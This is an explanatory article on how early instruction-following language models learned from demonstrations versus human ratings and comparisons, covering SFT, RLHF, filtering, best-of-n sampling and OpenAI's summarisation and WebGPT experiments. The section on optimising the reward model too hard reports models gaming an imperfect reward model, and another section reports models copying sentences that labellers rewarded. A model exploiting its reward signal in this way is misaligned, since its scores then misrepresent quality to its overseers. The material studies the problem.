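# Learning from rated outputs versus demonstrations in early instruction-following language models

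## What demonstrations, ratings and rankings train a model to do

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by choosing among them at random according to those probabilities. Assistants such as ChatGPT began as language models, which their developers then trained further on data from people. This data includes answers that people wrote and people's judgements of answers that a model wrote, either a rating of one answer or a ranking of several. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI used both kinds of data to train models. In their best-known experiments, people preferred the models that had learned from judgements as well as written answers. These experiments are easier to interpret after working out mathematically what each training method would produce if it worked perfectly.

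In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user wants. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) says that if the prompt (the text the user supplies) is a question, the model may continue with an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important. All of these follow questions in ordinary writing. Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of prompts and suitable answers, after which the model tends to carry out requests. It can take surprisingly little data. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert puts the minimum for a single domain at 1,000 to 10,000 good examples.

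In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected three kinds of human data for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Contractors wrote demonstrations, which are answers that show the model what to produce for a prompt. They also rated the overall quality of individual answers from 1 to 7, and ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each a judgement that one answer is better than another, so each ranking gives between 6 and 36 comparisons.

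A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but gives no information about the alternatives. A rating places an answer on a fixed scale, but two people who judge it equally good may score it differently. A comparison needs no scale and gives only an order, so an answer can be preferred even when both are poor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

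### Copying demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training with demonstrations as the targets. Training makes a number, the loss, as small as possible. In the form that Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, give, it is

SFT loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), averaged over the demonstrations.

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration y, and p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of y. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the sum of their logarithms is log p(y | x), the log probability of the complete answer. A demonstration with probability 0.5 therefore contributes a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.2 contributes 1.61.

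Suppose that half of all demonstrators would answer a prompt with A, 30% with B and 20% with C. The average loss is −0.5 log p(A) − 0.3 log p(B) − 0.2 log p(C), which is lowest when the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Even if everyone would judge C best, a model that always gave C would have an infinite loss, because it would assign probability zero to A and B, the answers most demonstrators would give.

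Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state that SFT minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training set's distribution of answers to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. SFT therefore trains the model to match the demonstrators' whole distribution of answers, including the bad ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticises SFT because it pushes the model to put probability on low-quality demonstrations too, and because its loss does not distinguish an invented fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want the model to have information about the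 misconception, but does not want half of the model's answers to assert it.

Real datasets often contain only one demonstration per prompt, and the network combines what it learns from similar prompts, so "the demonstrators' distribution" means something like the habits of a group of writers who answer similar requests. A developer can improve this distribution by hiring better writers or discarding weak answers, and the model is then trained to match the distribution of the answers that remain.

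### Scoring answers and training against the score

A comparison provides no text that the developer knows to be good, so it needs another route. The usual one is a reward model: a network, normally a copy of the language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r(x, y). Its developers assume that the scores relate to human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

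P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal scores, people should split evenly between them. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons and a lead of 2 to winning 88%. Training then minimises

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), averaged over comparisons in which a person preferred a to b.

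The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. The formula relies on an assumption about people's preferences, and Lambert describes it as an approximation that worked in early research and remained in use.

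Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. The language model samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in most early work proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the token probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

RLHF objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀).

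Here p is the model in training and p₀ is the model at the start of the stage, normally the SFT model. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of answers sampled from p. KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of log(p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)) over the same answers, and it grows as p favours answers that p₀ rarely gave. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL(p ‖ p₀).

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Korbak and colleagues extend the first reason by showing that without a penalty, the best solution puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly.

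### The distributions at which training aims

With the penalty, the best solution has a simple closed form. For a given prompt (left out from here on to keep the notation short) it is

RLHF target: p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by such a sum is renormalising. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes a few lines. The objective is the average, over answers from p, of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)). Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into −β log(p(y) / (p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))). Bringing in Z turns the denominator into the target, and the whole objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ target). The first term does not depend on p. The second is at its best, zero, only when p equals the target.

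In its ideal form, RLHF multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model, p₀, up or down according to its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with p₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to derive DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Filtered fine-tuning gets to a similar place by a plainer road. The developer samples answers from the model, asks people to mark them (or uses a reward model or an automatic checker), keeps the ones with the top mark and runs ordinary SFT on those. Let q(y) be the chance that answer y gets the top mark. The model produces y with probability p₀(y), and a share q(y) of those copies survive, so among the survivors y has the frequency

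filtering target: p₀(y) · q(y) / (the sum of p₀(y) · q(y) over all answers).

Singh and colleagues derive this product as the first step of expectation–maximisation, a classical statistical procedure, with SFT on the retained samples as the second step. OpenAI's FeedME was a similar method that trained on both human demonstrations and model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

One round of filtering has the same target as RLHF with β = 1 and a reward of log q(y), because q(y) equals exp(log q(y)). However, the two methods approach that target differently. SFT, on demonstrations or on survivors, minimises the divergence from the target to the model, and its loss becomes very large wherever the model misses something that the target contains. RLHF minimises the divergence from the model to the target, which is large when the model produces things that the target lacks. *SuperHF* (Mukobi,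 Chatain and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods in these terms. The direction of the divergence would make no difference if the network could match its target exactly.

### A worked example

A starting model that has copied the demonstrators above perfectly gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If raters give the top mark to A in 10% of cases, to B in 20% and to C in 60%, then out of every 100 samples, 5 of A, 6 of B and 12 of C pass the filter, or 23 in total. Fine-tuning on the samples that pass produces a model with probabilities of about 0.22, 0.26 and 0.52. If the developer samples from this new model, filters and fine-tunes again, the probabilities become about 0.06, 0.13 and 0.81.

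For RLHF, if the reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| Answer | Start | Chance of top mark | One round of filtering | Two rounds | Reward | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.5 |
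|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

RLHF does not train the model to give only C, because the penalty for moving that far from the starting model outweighs the extra reward. At β = 1, a model that always gave C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net value of 0.39. The unchanged starting model has a net value of 0.70, and the mixture in the table has 1.03, the highest possible. This mixture is worse than the starting model by the standard of SFT, because its loss on the original demonstrations is about a third higher, even though people prefer its answers.

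Halving β squares every factor exp(r/β), which is the same as applying the reweighting twice. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. In its setting, people pick one favourite from a pool of K samples, with odds that follow the Bradley–Terry rule, and the developer retrains the model on the favourites alone. For a very large pool, t rounds have the same target as RLHF with β = 1/t. One round can multiply an answer's probability by at most K, so small pools change the model less per round. The gains shrink over successive rounds because the guaranteed improvement at each step is proportional to how much the answers still vary in quality. In the limit of many rounds, the model gives only the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could already give, in their original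 proportions. Mixing in reference data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it began.

Raters who disagree complicate this only a little. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) considers two groups with different tastes. The factor for each answer is then the average of the two groups' factors, weighted by how often each group chooses.

Training does not always reach these targets. Mukobi and colleagues compared their own filtering method with PPO on models with about 7 billion parameters. In their hyperparameter sweeps of 100 runs, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward. Filtering also has a practical limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without the rejected samples keeps the model near the distribution that produced the data, so further progress soon requires fresh samples. Even with fresh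 samples, Singh and colleagues found diminishing returns after a couple of rounds when they used automatic checks to filter solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They suspected overfitting to a small set of training problems.

### Answers that the model almost never gives

Suppose the starting model also gives a fourth answer, D, once in a million samples, and every rater would give D the top mark. Both formulas multiply D's old probability by some factor, so D stays rare unless that factor is very large. One round of filtering would raise D's probability to about four in a million. For RLHF at β = 1 to give D half of the total probability, D's reward would have to be almost 15, compared with 2 for C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with that reward would lose to C about once in 380,000 comparisons.

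Even this is too optimistic, because filtering and PPO both work from answers the model has sampled. If an answer has probability s, the chance it turns up at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For D, that chance is about one in a thousand with a thousand samples. If D doesn't turn up, nobody rates it, and nothing in the training data directly favours it.

When someone writes D as a demonstration, SFT raises its probability, however rarely the model would have produced it. The initial loss on this demonstration is 13.8, compared with 0.69 for a demonstration of A. Goldberg gives the realistic example of "I don't know". If a model never gives this answer, reinforcement learning has no instance of it to reinforce, so he suggests introducing it through supervised training before continuing with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's training followed the same order.

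The limit is a practical one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every finite answer some positive probability, but many good answers are too rare to appear. They studied reinforcement learning with automatic checks of correctness, so their results apply to human ratings only by analogy. On hard graph-colouring problems, one of their trained models answered 96% correctly at the first attempt, against 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts per problem both reached 100%, so training had made the model more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve. Across all tasks, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved within the sampling budget, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

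Wu and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same mathematics dataset, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. The number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts fell on four of six benchmarks after reinforcement learning and on none after SFT. On Minerva, one of the six, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more questions with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

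The 48 new questions show that the barrier is not absolute. A likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding a way of working on one problem can raise the probability of a rare answer to another. The formulas above leave this out because they treat each prompt separately. A demonstration can also teach a poor answer in the same way that it can teach D. If a demonstrator makes a mistake that the model would never have made, SFT raises the probability of that mistake.

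## Summarising Reddit posts from human comparisons (2019–2020)

OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback on language models included summarisation, a task with plenty of free demonstrations. People who write long posts on the forum site Reddit often add a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). A public dataset, also called TL;DR, holds about 3 million such posts with their summaries. OpenAI had to pay labellers to compare summaries, however.

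### Labellers who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each post, the model wrote four summaries and a labeller picked the best. Offering four choices spread the time spent reading the post across more summaries. The reward model's loss was the Bradley–Terry loss extended from two answers to four.

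The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the changing samples.

On two simpler tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or a vividly descriptive way. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively.

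For summarisation, the team collected up to 60,000 human choices, either offline or online. Offline, labellers judged only summaries from the original model, before reinforcement learning began. Online, they kept judging new summaries from the model as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Online collection should help because a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries has to score unfamiliar text once the language model changes. According to the paper's introduction, labellers preferred the online model to the offline one 71% of the time on TL;DR, but the results table gives 64% to 36%. On news articles the split was 65% to 35%. The training runs behind these comparisons varied considerably. On TL;DR, for example, labellers preferred an online model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%.

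Labellers preferred the online model's summaries to those of a supervised model on 97% of Reddit posts, even though the supervised model had trained on far more than 60,000 examples. They also preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries on 96% of posts. However, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary, by 55% to 45%, and preferred them to the users' summaries by 97% to 3%.

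Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the online model's were accurate, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. This explanation doesn't account for why labellers so disliked summaries that people had written. The second is that some labellers checked for copied sentences because it was quick. On the four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers less than half the time (chance would be 25%).

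Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model reduced whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts to 6%, because the demonstrations had taught the model to paraphrase. But it paraphrased badly, and only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate. On 80% of posts, labellers preferred summaries from the model trained without demonstrations.

### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues used the same dataset with larger, GPT-3-style models and supervised the labellers much more closely. They trained feedback models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters in four steps.

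1. **Demonstrations.** The team removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could understand, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships. They held out about 5% for validation and trained the supervised models on the rest for a single pass.
2. **Comparisons.** Labellers chose the better of two summaries in 64,832 comparisons. The summaries came from Reddit users, supervised models and successive feedback models, and roughly 28,000 of the comparisons had the Reddit user's own summary on one side.
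3. **Reward model.** Starting from the supervised model, the team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO then trained the supervised model against the reward model for a million sampled summaries, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. Since this step needs posts but no reference summaries, it could draw on a larger set of 287,790 posts. The 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days.

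The team collected comparisons in batches, which gave them time to check quality. Labellers received paid training, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post. On a subset of two-way comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

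The main measure was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7B feedback model, the figure was about 70%. When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the 6.7B feedback model the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users' own summaries. The feedback models improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

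These numbers are consistent with the view that SFT teaches a model to match its demonstrators. A model that wrote exactly like Reddit users would win about half its comparisons with them, and the supervised model's share of top marks was only 3 points below theirs. Much of the feedback model's lead therefore came from writing better summaries than the demonstrations.

The advantage also held for news. The team tested the Reddit-trained models on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles without further training, and labellers rated the summaries.

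| Source of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B pretrained model, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B feedback model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (11B), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
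| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model scored close to a model trained on news summaries, with summaries little more than half as long. The 6.7B supervised model trained on Reddit scored below even the pretrained model. The reference summaries were easy to beat, since they lost to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers examined 20 cases where the references lost badly. The reference omitted a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. T5, an older model, scored above the references it was trained on, so supervised training can sometimes improve on its demonstrations too.

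### Length, judges and the missing demonstrations

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and longer summaries can cover more. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero estimates the result for summaries of equal length. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7B. With the same correction, labellers still preferred the 6.7B feedback model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time.

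There is no single right way to adjust for length. Using more of the 48-token limit may simply be a good way to summarise, in which case a correction would remove a real improvement. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the new version higher about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert says that RLHF tends to lengthen answers because average users like longer, more complete ones.

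The feedback models had another advantage, because the judges came from the same pool of labellers who had supplied the comparisons and followed the same instructions on what makes a good summary. The supervised models had learned from Reddit users who had never seen those instructions. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that such an evaluation shows only that a model fits its labellers' judgements, not that those judgements capture what the researchers care about. The high agreement between labellers and researchers in 2020 partly answers this concern. But a supervised model trained on summaries written to the same instructions would have been a fairer baseline.

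The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written under their own posts, and labellers thought fewer than a quarter of them deserved full marks. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers'. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of labeller time on writing high-quality demonstrations for SFT, but they call this prohibitively expensive and leave it to future work. Their results therefore show that comparisons can improve a model well beyond what it learns from a large set of free, mediocre demonstrations, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing good ones. OpenAI considered the cost of each kind of data again in its later work on web answers.

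### Optimising the reward model too hard

The feedback models improved by training against a reward model that only approximated the labellers' judgement. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against it by training several models on an earlier version of the reward model, with penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

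The final 1.3B and 6.7B models had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their supervised starting points. A model with a divergence of about 250 began its summary of a post from someone who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts reused the same odd words and often ended with pleas for help, but they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

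This is over-optimisation, which differs from overfitting. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model gets higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts. The scores no longer measure what people want. Over-optimisation also differs from the copying of 2019, which labellers liked. A more accurate reward model would protect against over-optimisation but would reproduce a labeller's bad habit more faithfully.

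Measuring over-optimisation with people requires many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6B-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they held out 10% for validation. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3B parameters, on the rest and optimised language models against the proxies. They then scored the results with the gold model and treated its scores as the measure of true quality.

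They described the change in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. α describes the initial gain and β the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The gold score peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 samples. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

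The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples and confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant and β fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

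Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for the shape of these curves. First, if the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, picking high-scoring answers partly selects for noise that happens to be high. When the two parts are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. This slows progress but never reverses it. A fall in the true score requires a second cause, such as a proxy that has learned a rule that stops working outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy might keep rewarding length after extra words had stopped helping.

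The same formula suggests why fresh comparisons might help. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each and α and β unchanged. Each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single stage would gain. This prediction supports collecting labels during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but Gao and colleagues did not test it and expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

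Their most surprising result was that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Its effect resembled stopping training early. They caution that this may depend heavily on their settings. PPO itself also limits how far the model moves at each update, so even runs without an explicit penalty were somewhat constrained. According to Lambert, the penalty remains the main way to limit over-optimisation in practice.

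Later work has filled in and qualified these findings. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Their argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model with a KL divergence of K can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). Separately, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, and the best of 2M draws is on average no more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Whichever limit is lower applies.

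They tested the rule with a 70B gold reward model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. The practical advice is to let K grow only with the logarithm of M. Returns on data diminish steeply under this rule. Raising the limit set by the data by 10% would take more than ten times the 64,832 comparisons of 2020.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) suggests that the same KL divergence may not be safe for every model. It studies a form of RLHF that rewards randomness in the model's outputs instead of penalising distance from the starting model. In models of 1B and 6.9B parameters, KL divergence grew steadily without immediate collapse, but a 2.8B model from the same family was severely over-optimised at similar values. Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate. These results can't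 be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues because the objective is different, but Gao and colleagues had tried only two sizes of language model when they found that the peak hardly moved.

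## Web answers and book summaries (2021)

In Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit experiments, the comparisons came from paid labellers, but the demonstrations were summaries that forum users had written for free. For two projects published in 2021, OpenAI paid people both to write demonstrations and to compare outputs, with much the same instructions for each task. One project trained a model called WebGPT to answer questions using a web browser, and the other trained models to summarise whole novels.

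### Answering questions with a browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received a written summary that included the question, the passages quoted so far, its past actions and the text of the current page. It replied with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage or finishing. The summary was its only record of earlier steps. When browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the question and the quoted passages, which became the answer's references.

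A pretrained model can't use this browser without demonstrations because it hasn't learned the command format. Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the browser. They also compared 21,548 pairs of answers. About 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the reward model, and the rest were used for evaluation.

A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. Comparisons were slow because contractors had to read two answers with their references. In the full procedure, they also rated the trustworthiness of the sources and marked how well each claim was supported, although for most of the project these steps were required only 10% of the time. Training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equal.

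Nakano and colleagues built four variants from this data. The results below are for the 175B model.

| Variant | Attempts per question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | 1 | Baseline |
| SFT, then RL against the reward model | 1 | Preferred to SFT 58% of the time |
| SFT with best-of-64 | 64 | Preferred to SFT 68% of the time |
| RL with best-of-64 | 64 | Little better than SFT with best-of-64 |

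They compared the last variant with best-of-64 on the SFT model, not with plain SFT. RL added little in that comparison, so the variant's win rate over plain SFT was presumably also close to 68%.

The team tuned the SFT baseline carefully, using human evaluations and reward-model scores to choose the number of passes through the demonstrations and the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and RL. Without it, they could have credited human feedback for a difference that came partly from a poorly tuned baseline.

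The best model was SFT with best-of-64. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit test, the team removed the model's citations and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions. The team considers the test against demonstrators more meaningful because both sides had references and similar styles, whereas many Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort answers.

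Nakano and colleagues infer from the 56% win rate against demonstrators that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates its demonstrators should not be expected to win more than half the time. They allow that such a model might still do so by being less erratic than the people it copies. The SFT model probably did worse than its demonstrators. Best-of-64 beat SFT 68% of the time and the demonstrators 56% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model SFT would beat the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. If so, much of the benefit of best-of-64 came from catching up with the demonstrators, and a smaller part from overtaking them.

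More demonstrations might have closed some of that gap. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's score by about 0.13 on a separate reward model that predicted human preferences well, which corresponds to a 53% win rate over the model trained on half as many. The 16,000 training comparisons took roughly 2,700 hours, enough time to write about 10,700 more demonstrations. That would have multiplied the total by 2.7 and, if the trend continued, given a win rate of about 55% over the original SFT model. With the same hours of labelling, RL reached 58% and best-of-64 reached 68%. By this estimate, comparisons were the better use of labelling time, but RL's lead is only a few points, and the team did not test the estimate by training an SFT model on the larger set of demonstrations.

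### Why best-of-64 did better than RL

Best-of-64 and RL used the same reward model, so the difference came from how they used it. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- Having many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation per question.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and choose between the results afterwards, whereas an RL model with one attempt must commit to a search before it has seen what the search will find.
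- Most of the reward model's training comparisons involved answers from SFT and best-of-n systems, so its scores may have been less reliable on the answers that RL produced.
- RL has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

They also offer two reasons why combining RL with best-of-n helped so little. Both methods optimise against the same imperfect scores, so a second round of optimisation may mostly exploit errors in those scores. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

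Best-of-64 requires extra computation for every question, because the model must run 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each and the reward model must score the 64 answers. RL does its extra computation during training and afterwards needs only one session per question. For a fixed amount of computation per question, the team found a moderate amount of best-of-n sampling efficient. Their efficient combinations were 4 samples for the 760M model, 16 for the 13B model and 64 for the 175B model. A developer can avoid the repeated sampling and scoring by fine-tuning a model on the selected answers.

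### How far best-of-n moves a model

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from the ranks of the answers. Suppose that no two answers receive the same score, and let u(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank of at most u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is n · uⁿ⁻¹, so

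best-of-n distribution: p₀(y) · n · u(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is again the starting probability multiplied by a factor that rises with the score. The factor never exceeds n, so 64 samples can make an answer at most 64 times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

The selected answers' ranks have density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and integration by parts gives

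E[log u] = ∫₀¹ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du = −∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n.

Substituting this gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from the same distribution and also gives the win rate over a single sample, which is n/(n + 1) if the judge ranks answers exactly as the reward model does. The single sample is compared with n others from the same model, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best.

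| n | KL divergence | Win rate with a judge who agrees with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

WebGPT's 68% win rate was far below the theoretical 98%. The reward model was imperfect, but two WebGPT labellers also agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Gui and colleagues show that no other way of reweighting the answers could beat best-of-n's theoretical win rate by as much as one percentage point at the same KL divergence.

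Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the n samples. They show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 64 samples and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.01. Paragraph-length answers should easily meet this condition.

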